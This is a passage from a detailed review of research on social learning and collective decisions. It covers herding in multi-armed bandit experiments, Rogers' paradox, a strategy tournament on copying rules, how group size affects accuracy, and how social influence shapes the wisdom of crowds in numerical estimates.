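When θ averaged 3 and σ averaged 0.3, larger groups were more accurate before the change but recovered more slowly after it, a trade-off between accuracy and flexibility. Any one player's winnings are a noisy guide to which machine is best. The majority's choice draws on the experience of many players, so following it helps a group settle on the right machine. But that experience is from the past, so following the majority also keeps the group on the same machine after a better one appears.

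With θ = 3 and σ = 0.9, copying no longer reliably made larger groups more accurate, even before the change. When both values were high, groups settled almost at random on the good machine or a poor one and stayed there, so most did either very well or very badly. Players copied so much that their choices reflected little of what anyone had won, much as in an information cascade.

Groups of three were less prone to this. Toyokawa and colleagues explain that two players out of three are more likely to try something else at the same moment than six out of ten. For example, if each player has a 10 per cent chance of straying in any round, at least two out of three will stray together about once in 36 rounds, and at least six out of ten about once in 6,800.

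*A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* (Tump, Deffner and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same pattern with five simulated players choosing between two options. Halfway through, the better option becomes the worse one. Without copying, only some of the players learned which option was better. With σ = 0.3 and θ = 1.5, all of them learned it and then switched after the change. With σ = 0.7 and θ = 5, they quickly agreed on the better option but stayed with it after it became the worse one.

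### How much did people copy?

The real players' σ averaged about 0.3, so their own experience usually counted for more than the group's choices. This was too little copying to produce the extreme herding in the simulations, where groups settled on machines regardless of quality. People in larger groups copied more, but they didn't have a higher θ. The average θ was 1.65 at low uncertainty, 3.0 at moderate and 2.67 at high. If the other players split 6, 2 and 1 across three machines, these values give the most popular machine 81, 96 and 94 per cent of the social influence.

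Players differed widely in σ, which the average doesn't show. The model sets each player's σ with two parameters, one for its starting level and one for its drift. A player with average values of both would start with a σ of about 0.18 at low uncertainty, 0.09 at moderate and 0.10 at high, and finish at 0.05 or below. The overall mean was 0.3, so some players must have had a much higher σ.

Not all of those players were copying the majority. Toyokawa and colleagues used the fitted θ to sort people into those who favoured popular machines, those who avoided them, and those for whom popularity seemed to make no difference (θ near 0). A high σ means avoiding popular machines more often for the second group and choosing at random more often for the third, so the average σ across all three groups doesn't measure how much people followed the crowd.

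Most players' σ fell during the game, as expected if they trusted their own experience more as they gained it. But some players at moderate and high uncertainty copied more as time went on, and these tended to be the strongest conformists. They seem to have explored for themselves early on and then settled into following the majority. This is sensible if the machines never change, but if they do, these players depend on the group's knowledge just when it goes out of date.

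### Do harder tasks trap larger groups?

Toyokawa and colleagues conclude that herding is most likely in large groups facing difficult tasks, though the results only partly support this. They argue that people conform more when tasks are difficult and copy more when groups are large, and that the two together trap the group. Tump and colleagues repeat the point about difficulty in their review, writing that people in harder tasks conformed more and so tended to stay with an outdated option.

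| | Low uncertainty | Moderate uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average θ (95% credible interval) | 1.65 (0.83 to 2.82) | 3.00 (1.57 to 4.85) | 2.67 (1.80 to 3.73) |
| Group members who favoured popular machines | 79% | 82% | 65% |
| Change in odds of picking the best machine after round 40, per standard deviation of group size | +95% | −23% | −10% |
| Simulated runs in which large groups beat small ones after the change | 59.5% | 30.5% | 50.8% |

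The third row comes from a regression on the players' actual behaviour. Being in a larger group made people considerably more likely to find the new machine at low uncertainty, but less likely at moderate uncertainty. The effect was also negative at high uncertainty, but Toyokawa and colleagues say it was too small to see in a plot of the groups' performance.

For the last row, they gave each simulated player the fitted values of a randomly chosen participant from the same kind of group, then ran 10,000 simulations at each level of uncertainty. After the change, the large groups again did better at low uncertainty and clearly worse at moderate uncertainty. At high uncertainty, the result was close to 50–50.

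The trap appears when the task goes from easy to moderately hard, then almost disappears when it gets harder still. Conformity (θ) was nearly as high at high uncertainty as at moderate uncertainty, so it doesn't explain this by itself. A bigger difference is that fewer people followed the crowd at high uncertainty. Only 65 per cent favoured popular machines, while 8 per cent avoided them and 27 per cent were closer to choosing at random. Those who favoured popular machines had an average σ of only about 0.1, so their high θ had little effect on what they chose. Those who avoided them had a σ of about 0.5, so they often tried options the rest of the group had given up on.

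Toyokawa and colleagues suggest that this variety reduced herding but made groups less accurate. An old answer can trap a group only if most of its members have settled on it. When the machines differ by 0.3 cents and the payoffs are noisy, people may never agree strongly enough for this to happen. If so, groups are most likely to get trapped on tasks that are hard enough to make people rely on one another but easy enough for them to agree.

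Even at moderate uncertainty, the trap was fairly mild when groups are compared with solitary players. People in groups did better than solitary players from round 9 to round 40 and again from round 67 to the end, and clearly worse only in rounds 42 to 45. A player given the choice should therefore have joined a group. The evidence that groups became trapped comes more from comparing larger groups with smaller ones.

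The evidence for the other side of the trade-off, that larger groups are more accurate before the change, comes mainly from the simulations. In the experiment, the estimated effect of group size before round 41 was positive but small at all three levels of uncertainty. The credible intervals included zero at low and moderate uncertainty and just touched it at high uncertainty. Groups as a whole reliably outperformed solitary players before the change only at moderate uncertainty.

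This affects what advice the study supports. In a popular account, Undark's *If Bees Can Prevent Bad Information From Going Viral, so Can We*, Toyokawa recommends dividing groups into smaller ones or breaking tasks into easier steps. The evidence supports breaking up tasks fairly well, since large groups coped best with the change when the machines were easy to tell apart. Dividing the group would have helped at moderate uncertainty, but at low uncertainty it would have made people slower to find the new machine.

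### How far can we trust these results?

The evidence on group size is weaker than it looks from the number of players. The large groups at low uncertainty had 12 to 16 members each and 43 in total, so there must have been only three groups. The 52 people in large groups at moderate uncertainty formed at most six groups. Members of a group influence each other, so 43 players in three groups provide much less evidence than 43 players who didn't interact. The regression allows for differences between individuals but not between groups, so its credible intervals are probably too narrow.

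Toyokawa and colleagues also didn't assign people to groups of different sizes at random. They varied the capacity of an online waiting room from 10 to 30, and people who arrived after a game had begun entered a new room that stayed open for five minutes. Fewer people arrived as the advertisement slipped down Mechanical Turk's list of tasks, so later groups tended to be smaller. People who pick up a task as soon as it appears may differ from those who find it two hours later, and the researchers can't separate such differences from the effect of group size. They did assign the level of uncertainty to sessions at random, so their comparison of uncertainty levels doesn't have this problem.

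The sorting of players into types is also rough. Toyokawa and colleagues classed someone as favouring popular machines if the 50 per cent credible interval for their θ (a range with an even chance of containing the true value) lay entirely above zero. They chose this lenient standard after testing the method on 572 simulated players whose true values they knew. The usual 95 per cent interval would have wrongly classed 400 of these players as choosing at random. The 50 per cent interval wrongly classed 106 as choosing at random and 37 others as having a preference for or against popular machines.

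The method also had trouble detecting people whose θ was between 0 and 1, and counted some of them as choosing at random. This makes the drop to 65 per cent at high uncertainty harder to interpret. When σ is only 0.1, other people's choices affect a player so little that θ is hard to estimate from the data. Some people who seemed to choose at random may have been following the crowd too weakly to be detected.

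A group can also get stuck without any herding. Some of the simulated groups at low uncertainty stayed on the old machine even though conformity was weak. Toyokawa and colleagues think this happened because players at low uncertainty explored little once they had found a machine they liked. Ten people who each stay put because of their own past winnings look just like a herd. Researchers can tell the two apart only with a model that separates experience from copying and describes both correctly.

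After the change at low uncertainty, the groups of 12 and 16 and one of the groups of 9 performed above the model's 95 per cent range. These players were more flexible than the fitted values implied, so they may have used the group's choices more cleverly than the model can represent. For instance, they may have noticed that a machine was gaining followers, while the model includes only the number of people who chose it in the last round.

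The model also assumes that copying affects what people choose but not what they believe about the machines. Tump and colleagues describe an alternative in which seeing others choose an option makes it seem more valuable, and they mention an experiment in which this explained people's choices better. The difference could matter after a change, because only people who copied the group without revising their own estimates would still have those estimates to return to.

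Toyokawa and colleagues say their findings show that wisdom and herding can be predicted from people's learning strategies. They tested whether the model could reproduce the behaviour of the same players whose choices they had used to fit it. It mostly could, which is a useful check, but predicting how new groups would behave in a new game would be a much harder test.

The game was also narrow. It had only one change, always at the same point, which made a poor option better without making the favourite any worse. Players saw how many people chose each machine but never what those people won. If Eve could have shown the others her winnings, a single discovery might have moved the group. In many real settings people can see at least some of one another's results, so the trap may be weaker there.

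### Paying people to agree

*Conformity and Group Performance* (Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2023) has since tested, in a randomised experiment, whether conformity itself makes groups less flexible. In the experiment, 240 students chose between two buttons for 100 rounds, some alone and some in groups of three. In each group, the majority's choice determined what everyone earned. In half of the groups, chosen at random, members also lost two points each time they were in the minority and gained one each time they were in the majority.

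One button earned an average of 5.8 points a round and the other 3.4. After round 60, the better button's average fell to 1 point. Unlike in the slot-machine game, the button that had been better became much worse, and players saw after every round what the other button would have earned. They could therefore learn about the change without having to explore.

| | Chose the better button, rounds 1–60 | Chose the better button, rounds 61–100 |
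|---|---|---|
| Groups with rewards for agreeing | 79% | 37% |
| Groups without such rewards | 69% | 54% |
| Individuals | 63% | 54% |
| Individuals shown all past payoffs | 70% | 60% |

Rewarding agreement clearly made groups slower to adapt. Before the change, rewarded groups did better than unrewarded ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.146). Their advantage over individuals was clearer (p = 0.013). As in the slot-machine experiment, the evidence that conformity reduces flexibility is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. The harm was temporary, and by the last ten rounds the difference between the two kinds of group was no longer statistically clear.

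An earlier study found that groups adapt more slowly than individuals and suggested that this was because groups remember more of the past. Abofol and colleagues also tested this explanation (last row of the table). They gave some individuals a perfect memory by listing every past payoff on the screen, and these people adapted at least as well as anyone else.

Players' individual choices show how the groups rewarded for agreeing became stuck. Just after the change, a player in the minority was right more than 60 per cent of the time, because the majority was still following what it had learned earlier. In groups without these rewards, being in the minority then had less influence on whether players changed their choice next time, but it remained a strong influence in groups with them.

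This supports the idea that conformity can trap a group, but the reason for conforming was different. The slot-machine players had reason to match one another only because others might know something. Abofol and colleagues' players lost points for dissenting, and a lone dissenter couldn't change the group's decision, so someone who had noticed the change could have good reason to keep choosing the worse button until a second member was ready to switch. Groups that punish dissent may stay with a bad option even when most members know it is worse, whereas the slot-machine players were stuck because too few of them had found out.

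### Is there a right amount of copying?

The best amount of copying depends on how often the world changes and how noisy people's own evidence is. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026), a modelling study, found that a level of social influence that lets a group track changes well under some conditions can lock it into an outdated answer under others, even if its members behave as before. In the model, the sudden drop in accuracy that comes with becoming locked in happened only when noise exceeded a certain level. When changes came fast enough, average accuracy could fall below 50 per cent, worse than guessing, because the group kept settling on answers that had just become wrong.

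This makes it hard to choose a good level of copying in advance. The slot-machine players didn't know that anything would change, and for 40 rounds those who followed the majority had little reason to regret it. A habit may work well for a long time only because conditions are stable.

Copying can also increase exploration. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) combined simulations with experiments on 585 people who learned by trial and error which options paid best. Many people who learn this way become too cautious. If a risky option is better on average but happens to pay badly the first few times, they stop trying it and never find out that they were unlucky. The study found that a modest tendency to follow the majority could counteract this, because it led people to sample more of the options. Someone who has given up on the risky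 option may try it again after seeing others choose it, and can then correct their estimate. Tump and colleagues report that strong conformity instead made groups even more cautious than their members would have been alone.

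## Which copying habits protect a group from herding?

Besides how much to copy, people can choose when and whom to copy. Researchers have documented at least 26 rules for doing so, according to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025). Much of the research on choice tasks covers four of these rules, and each can fail in a different way.

| Rule | Information it needs | How it spreads a good option | How it can fail |
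|---|---|---|---|
| Copy when uncertain | A sense of how likely one is to be wrong | People with poor evidence adopt the choices of people with better evidence | If everyone is unsure, people copy others who are also copying |
| Copy the majority | How many people chose each option | Once most people have found the option, the rest follow | After a change, people go back to the old favourite |
| Copy those with higher payoffs | What others chose and what they earned | One person's discovery can spread while it is still rare | People copy someone who was merely lucky |
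| Avoid the majority | How many people chose each option | Somebody keeps trying the options that others have dropped | People leave a good option once it becomes popular |

### Why copiers need other people to explore

Copying spreads discoveries but rarely produces new ones. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers used this to argue that copying need not make a population better off, even if it evolves because it benefits the copier.

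Suppose one of many crops is best, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a different crop becomes the best. Some farmers run trials, which always identify the best crop but use up 30 per cent of the harvest. Others plant whatever a randomly chosen farmer planted last year, which uses up none of it. The best crop is worth 1 and any other crop is worth 0.

When copiers are rare, they earn 0.9 on average, compared with 0.7 for farmers who run trials. More farmers therefore start copying. But they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be several years old. If a share s of farmers copy, the share planting the right crop, q, settles where q = (1 − s) + 0.9sq. A copier earns 0.9q, which is

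0.9(1 − s)/(1 − 0.9s).

Copiers earn 0.82 when half the farmers copy and zero when they all do. At 74 per cent, copiers earn 0.7, the same as everyone else, so nobody gains by switching. The village then earns the same as it would have if nobody had ever copied. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (2024) describes how this result, known as Rogers' paradox, puzzled researchers and led many to modify the model.

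The village would do best with slightly under half its farmers copying, which gives an average of 0.76. But if farmers act in their own interest, more of them will copy, because anyone running trials could earn more that way. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026), a review, describes this as a free-rider problem. In theory, people who can watch others explore will explore too little themselves. The experimental evidence is mixed, although several studies have found less exploration in groups.

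*When does selection favor learning from the old?* (2022) explains that copying can raise average earnings if it makes individual learning cheaper or more accurate. One way to do this, called critical social learning, is to copy first and investigate only if the result is unsatisfactory. If all the farmers did this, and could spot a bad crop in time to run trials, they would need trials only in years when the best crop changed, and would earn 0.97 on average.

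This rule depends on people noticing that something is wrong. In the slot-machine experiment of Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland, the machine that players had favoured kept paying as well as before when a better one appeared. Players who explored only after a disappointing result might therefore never have explored.

### A tournament of copying rules

Rogers compared two very simple rules. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell and colleagues, 2010) tested 104 submitted strategies in a computer tournament, with a €10,000 prize for the best.

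Each strategy controlled simulated agents that could learn up to 100 behaviours with different payoffs. In each round, an agent made one of three moves. "Innovate" revealed the payoff of a random behaviour the agent didn't know. "Observe" gave an error-prone report of what another agent was doing and how much it earned. "Exploit" used a known behaviour and was the only move that earned anything. The payoffs changed at random over time. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and agents with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy.

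The entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed all together under many conditions. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation. *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, won both stages and learned almost entirely by observing. When Rendell and colleagues altered it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

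Copying did well even though agents learned no new behaviour from 53 per cent of Observe moves in the first stage. It worked because agents normally used the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out the worst ones before others could copy them. The tournament's payoffs had an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few high ones. If a random behaviour has an average payoff of 1, the better of two averages 1.5 and the best of five averages 2.28. An agent who copied someone with five behaviours to choose from could therefore expect more than twice the payoff of one who innovated. In further simulations where copiers couldn't benefit from this filtering, copying did poorly.

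The successful entries also spent little time learning and concentrated it in periods when payoffs had dropped. *Discountmachine* gave old information less weight. If a behaviour paid w when last seen i rounds ago, the average behaviour pays m, and payoffs change with probability p each round, its expected payoff is

w(1 − p)ⁱ + m[1 − (1 − p)ⁱ].

For example, if a behaviour paid 10, the average is 2 and p is 0.1, the estimate falls to 6.7 after five rounds and 3.0 after twenty. In the model of the slot-machine players, estimates did not drift toward the average over time like this.

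But the tournament rewarded strategies for displacing others, whether or not they helped the population. Rendell and colleagues found that the finalists that did best in competition tended to produce the lowest average payoffs when everyone used them. The heavy copiers depended on other strategies' discoveries, much as Rogers' copiers did.

They also benefited from mistakes, because an agent that misread what it saw could introduce a behaviour nobody was using without deliberately innovating. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, report that without these errors, more copying was associated with lower average payoffs (a correlation of −0.30). *Discountmachine* still won without the errors, as long as other strategies were there to innovate.

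### Following the majority or following success

Agents in the tournament's first stage saw only one other agent at a time, so they couldn't follow a majority. In *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008) compared majority copying with payoff copying in an evolutionary model. Learners choose between two behaviours after looking at three people from the previous generation. The better behaviour pays off 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent.

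The table shows the effect of applying each rule once, when 30 or 70 per cent of people start with the better behaviour. The figures follow from the model's equations, except in the last row, which adds a rule McElreath and colleagues didn't include.

| Rule | If 30% use the better behaviour | If 70% use the better behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one person at random | 30% | 70% |
| Copy the majority of three | 22% | 78% |
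| Copy the behaviour with the higher average payoff | 52% | 85% |
| Copy the higher payoff, or the majority if tied | 51% | 87% |
| Copy the minority of three, unless all agree | 47% | 53% |

Majority copying helps when most people are already right, but does harm just after a change, when most are wrong. Payoff copying helps in both cases because people can see that a behaviour has a good payoff even when it is rare. Using the majority only to break ties gives a small gain in stable times and does little harm after a change.

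In simulated evolution, one of the two payoff rules usually took over. Individual learning won when the environment was very unstable and enough was at stake to make such learning worthwhile. Pure majority copying won only when the environment hardly changed.

McElreath and colleagues then had 163 students choose on a computer whether to plant wheat or potatoes. The students worked in groups of four to seven and could look up what others in their group had planted and harvested in the previous season. One crop yielded 13 units on average and the other 10. The students mostly behaved like the fourth rule in the table, comparing payoffs first and relying on the majority when payoffs were similar. They also learned much faster than students in the researchers' earlier experiments, who couldn't see one another's payoffs.

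The experiment didn't test whether payoff copying leads a group to abandon an outdated choice, because the better crop could change only when the students moved to a new "farm", and they knew when that happened.

Payoff copying also becomes less reliable as luck matters more. A student growing the worse crop would out-earn one growing the better crop about one time in seven in the noisier version of the task, but less than once in 700 in the steadier version. Copying the top earner makes the problem worse in a large group, where somebody is bound to be lucky.

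When performance is easier to judge, copying the leader can be a sensible habit. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018) studied contests in which entrants could see and reuse each other's code. Half of the entries had a similarity score above 0.9 with the current leader's entry, where 1 means identical. At least half of the lines were new in only 3.8 per cent of entries. Copying the leader spreads good code quickly but leaves few people working on a different approach.

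### When people choose to copy

People don't seem to follow any one of these rules all the time. In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) ran four experiments with 255 people in all. The six tasks included deciding which of two lines was longer and whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles.

In two of the experiments, people answered alone, rated their confidence, saw others' answers and then answered again. They were more likely to switch to the majority's answer if the majority was more lopsided or they were less confident. Unsure people were more often wrong, so copying when uncertain tended to replace worse answers with better ones.

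In the other two experiments, participants could either examine the problem themselves, at a cost, or see others' answers. They copied more when the problem was hard, when examining it cost more and when more people's answers were available. With practice, they relied less on the answers of one or three people, but no less on the answers of five. When Morgan and colleagues offered them the answer of one participant whose rank they knew, they preferred to copy successful participants, and low scorers were especially keen to copy high scorers.

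People conformed in the strict sense, copying the majority more than in proportion to its size, only under some conditions. In the shape task, they did so when they were unsure and saw many answers, as many as twelve. Even then, a bare majority was not enough to sway them, because they also weighed their own judgement.

These findings show that individuals copy sensibly, but not that groups of them avoid herding, because the design prevented herds from forming. Most of the answers people saw came from earlier participants or from the researchers, so copying didn't change what anyone else saw. In the one task with live answers, anyone who tried to copy a copier was told so and had to guess. Outside the laboratory, people who copy when uncertain may unknowingly follow others who were just as uncertain.

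Some people copy less than they should. In an online quiz described in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (2020), among participants who could see others' success or how often others had been copied, those who copied more scored higher. But only 19 of 225 people copied on more than half of the 100 questions.

People may not have a separate copying rule for each situation. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that ordinary learning from rewards can explain several of these rules. Someone who does well after choosing popular options learns to value popularity, and someone who does well after choosing what successful people choose learns to value success. If so, a long stable period could teach people to follow the majority just before conditions change and doing so becomes a bad idea. The best rule may also depend on the learner. The simulation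 study *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) found that limits on what learners can represent shift the balance between copying at random, copying the majority and copying the fittest.

### Is it useful to avoid the majority?

Avoiding the majority is a poor way to find the best option because it pulls a population towards an even split, whichever option is more popular (see the table of copying rules). It can still help the group if a few people do it, since they keep testing options that everyone else has abandoned.

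Copying the minority can also be right for someone who has reason to think that other people's situation is different. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* (2022) tested this by telling people whether those they could copy had played the same game or one with a different best answer. When the games differed and this information was reliable, copying the minority was the better rule.

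Another possibility is to seek out unusual opinions without rejecting popular ones. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (2021) starts from the problem that following the crowd gradually removes the independent opinions that make crowds accurate. In its model, people benefit from listening to original opinions and from being listened to. This gives them a reason to hold original opinions, so diversity can persist. The result depends on the second benefit, because people who gain nothing from being listened to have less reason to differ from the crowd.

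### How mild conformity can correct excessive caution

Mild conformity can bring people back to a good but risky option they gave up on too early. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Wataru Toyokawa and Wolfgang Gaissmaier work out how this happens and when it fails.

In the basic model, a safe option always pays 1, while a risky option's payoff varies but averages 1.5. Psychologists call dropping the risky option after a few bad results the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids all stoves. The effect is worst for people who react strongly to recent results (a high learning rate, α) and stick firmly to whatever looks best (a high β). In this task, solitary learners end up preferring the safe option if α(β + 1) exceeds 2.

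Suppose someone has given up on the risky option and would choose the safe one 95 per cent of the time if left alone. Of the others, 70 per cent are choosing the safe option. With a social learning weight (σ) of 0.3 and copying in proportion to popularity (θ = 1), this person's chance of choosing the safe option is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%.

The disappointed individual's chance of trying the risky option has risen from 5 to 12.5 per cent, even though most of the group avoids it, because the group avoids it less strongly than the individual does. Some of those who try it again do well and stay with it, which shrinks the majority choosing the safe option. Once most people prefer the risky option, conformity helps to keep them there.

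Strong conformity removes this benefit. With θ = 4, a 70 per cent majority has 97 per cent of the social influence, and the chance of trying the risky option falls to about 4.5 per cent, slightly lower than without copying. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's equations show that when both σ and θ are high, the group can settle on either option, depending on where it starts. When both are moderate and the risky option's advantage is large enough, the group settles on the risky option from any starting point.

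In simulated groups of five, performance fell when members differed in how much they relied on social information (σ), because those with a very high σ hardly used their own experience. Differences in the strength of conformity (θ) had little effect. A few strong conformists did little harm as long as the other members were flexible enough to prevent a large majority from forming.

The experiments provide stronger evidence for the mechanism than for a rescue. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier compared 185 people who played alone with 400 who played in groups of two to eight. On average, people gave others' choices a weight of only about 0.1 and conformed mildly, with a mean θ between 1.4 and 1.8. Those who copied more chose the better risky option more often, but most people still preferred the safe options. The researchers estimated each person's copying from their choices and couldn't assign people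 to copy more or less.

The effect reversed in a version where the risky option paid less on average. Copying led some people to choose that option more often and slightly reduced performance. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier argue that this matters little because riskier options often do pay more in real life. That may be true of foraging, but it is a large assumption about every setting in which people copy.

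### Paying people for their own accuracy

If copying is a form of free-riding, people should copy less when they are paid for the group's success. Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, tested this with 141 people in 23 groups. Participants marked where they thought places were on a map of London, then answered again, sometimes after seeing a star at the group's average position. They earned entries in a prize draw for the accuracy of either their own answer or the group's average.

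When the prize depended on people's own accuracy, seeing the star made their answers less diverse and the group's average less accurate. Bazazi and colleagues put the probability of each effect at over 99 per cent. When the prize depended on the group, the probabilities were 73 and 69 per cent, which is little evidence of either effect.

This fits the free-riding explanation. Moving towards the group average is a good way to improve one's own answer, while someone paid for the group's accuracy has a reason to keep contributing what they know. But it doesn't establish that group rewards restore diversity, because finding strong evidence of an effect under one reward and weak evidence under the other doesn't directly test whether the effects differ. Over all the trials, diversity and accuracy didn't clearly differ between the two kinds of reward.

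The loss of diversity alone also can't explain the loss of accuracy, since people can converge on their average without changing it. Perhaps the people with the best first answers changed their answers the most, or perhaps the star discouraged people from reconsidering the question.

Bazazi and colleagues describe theoretical work in which the best scheme for individuals rewards them for being accurate when most others are wrong, because a correct answer that everybody already has adds little to the group. For this to work, someone must eventually learn the right answer, and people need some idea of what the majority thinks before they can aim to differ from it.

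### Why small groups can beat large ones

A group can behave like a herd even if nobody copies, because its members may all rely on the same source. In that case, adding people to a vote can make it less accurate. Kao and Couzin studied this in a model of animal groups in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014). *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* (2019) describes the two kinds of cue involved, one that each member samples independently and one that gives everyone the same information.

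Suppose each person votes by a shared report half the time and by their own observation the other half. The report is right 60 per cent of the time, and each observation is right 80 per cent of the time. When the report is right, each person votes correctly with probability 0.9. When the report is wrong, that probability falls to 0.4.

| Number of voters | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
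| 3 | 72.4% |
| 5 | 72.2% |
| 11 | 69.8% |
| 101 | 60.8% |

A few extra voters help because their separate observations cancel out some of one another's mistakes. In a large group, though, the result depends almost entirely on the report. If the report is wrong, about 60 per cent of people vote the wrong way, so the majority in a large group is reliably wrong. In a small group, enough people may happen to use their own observations to produce a correct majority.

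Large groups do much better if the shared report is good. If the report were right 90 per cent of the time, 101 voters would be right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for one person. However, according to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Decision-Making*, the usual wisdom-of-crowds pattern appeared in only a minority of the environments modelled. More often, accuracy was highest at a limited, often small, group size.

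Couzin points out in Princeton University's *Too many chefs* (2014) that the relevant group size is the number of individuals who make the decision. A large shoal of fish can keep the protection of numbers while a few members choose its direction. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* finds that dividing a large group into subgroups can have a similar effect. Subgroups lose some information, which hurts accuracy if everyone's evidence is independent but can help if a poor shared source would otherwise decide the vote.

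## What happens to numerical estimates when people see each other's numbers?

Social influence should distort numerical estimates less easily than votes, because people can move part of the way towards one another. The best-known experiment concluded that seeing other people's estimates can undermine the wisdom of crowds, but its data support a narrower conclusion. Scientific American told readers not to let their friends see each other's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar, because influence can "render the crowd incorrect". Much of the argument that followed arose because the two sides measured different things.

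### The Zurich experiment

Lorenz and colleagues divided 144 students into groups of twelve. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered six questions about Switzerland's population density, the length of its border with Italy, how many inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006, and how many murders, rapes and assaults the country registered that year. They answered each question five times in a row.

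In the control condition, students saw only their own last answer before answering again. In another condition, they also saw the arithmetic mean of the group's twelve answers. In the third, they saw all twelve answers and a chart of how each person's answers had changed. Every group answered two questions in each condition, and the researchers varied which questions these were so that four groups answered each question in each condition.

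Each of the five answers earned 1.40 Swiss francs if it was within 10 per cent of the truth, and smaller amounts if it was within 20 or 40 per cent. Students learned the truth only after their fifth answer. They earned nothing for agreeing with the group, so those who moved towards it presumably thought that doing so would make their answers more accurate.

Lorenz and colleagues calculated diversity and collective error from the logarithms of the guesses, which makes the geometric mean the group's combined answer. They reported three effects:

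- **Social influence effect.** When students saw other people's answers, diversity fell sharply but collective error did not fall significantly. In the control condition, neither changed much.
- **Range reduction effect.** The truth moved towards the edge of the group's guesses. The researchers' score for this is the number of guesses on whichever side of the truth has fewer, so in a group of twelve it runs from 6 (half on each side) to 0 (all on one side). It was about one point lower with social information.
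- **Confidence effect.** Students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers. It rose significantly more when they had seen other people's answers.

The second effect is partly arithmetic. In the earlier example, four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140 when the truth is 100, so two are on each side. If they all move three quarters of the way to their mean of 105, only one is still below 100. If they all adopt 105, none is, and the score drops from 2 to 0. Yet the mean hasn't changed, and everyone is now 5 away from the truth, when the closest person used to be 10 away.

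Whether influence "undermines" crowd wisdom also depends on how wisdom is defined. Lorenz and colleagues count a crowd as wise only if its members' individual answers are far apart, so a crowd whose members all learn the right answer stops being wise by their definition. Influence can therefore undermine crowd wisdom without making anybody less accurate.

### Do individuals improve?

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that after seeing other people's answers, the students gave better answers themselves and stood to earn more. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this, but their own concern was with the group. They said the individual improvement was to be expected because, by the diversity prediction theorem, average individual error has to fall if diversity falls and collective error stays the same.

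Farrell's point weakens the third effect, though. Students rated their confidence in their own answers, which had become more accurate on average, so they had some reason to be more confident. Rauhut and colleagues reply that students learned their earnings only after giving these ratings. But people who have just adjusted a guess after seeing eleven others have reason to feel surer of it even before they see the result. They may still have become too confident, but a six-point scale can't show this, because a 4 or a 5 doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy.

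Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment and seemed to get the opposite result. Undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania twice estimated 16 quantities, such as the height of the world's tallest building and the percentage of Americans with a pet. In one condition, 92 people worked alone. In the other two, with 92 to 96 people each, groups of eight to ten saw one another's first answers and confidence ratings and discussed them in an online chat for 90 seconds. The experimenters paid people for their own accuracy in one of these group conditions and for the accuracy of their group's median in the other.

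People who worked alone did not significantly improve on any question. After a discussion, second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, under both individual and group pay. On the question about the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet), the median error fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 with individual pay and from 2,093 to 948 with group pay. Discussion didn't help on the question about pets. The kind of pay made no consistent difference.

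On about two thirds of the questions, people who had a discussion also ended up more accurate than people who worked alone. This comparison is less reliable because accuracy sometimes differed between conditions before anybody had talked. When people were asked how much of the country's land Texas occupies, the median error of their first estimates was 6.9 percentage points among those working alone and 2.9 in the group-pay condition.

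Gürçay and colleagues conclude that discussion improved the groups' aggregate estimates, but their main tests compare the errors of individuals. They also found a benefit in Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich data when they analysed it in the same way. When they analysed their own data using the Zurich study's measure, the logarithm of each guess divided by the truth, they reached virtually the same conclusions as that study.

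The same set of guesses can support both conclusions. Suppose the truth is 100, and two people guess 10 and 1,000 before talking and 50 and 200 afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, their errors are −1 and +1 before and −0.3 and +0.3 after. The average error is zero both times, so the centre of the group hasn't moved, but the average size of the errors falls from 1 to 0.3. Gürçay and colleagues report that on their open-ended questions, the size of the logarithmic error gave the same results as the plain distance from the truth. This suggests that logarithms were not the main reason for the disagreement. It came mostly from whether the studies measured the error of the group, which lets opposite errors cancel, or the average error of its members, which doesn't. Gürçay and colleagues also used more powerful statistical tests.

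Their finding that confidence didn't consistently rise is also compatible with the Zurich results. In the discussion conditions, people rated their confidence by saying how many others in the group would do worse than them, so if everyone improved, nobody had reason to give a higher number.

The benefit to individuals now looks well established. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six experiments, including these two, and found the benefit even among the most skilled participants. They judged each person's skill from answers to other questions, because some of the best first guesses on any one question are lucky, and lucky guesses tend to get worse when people revise them.

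### Does the average improve?

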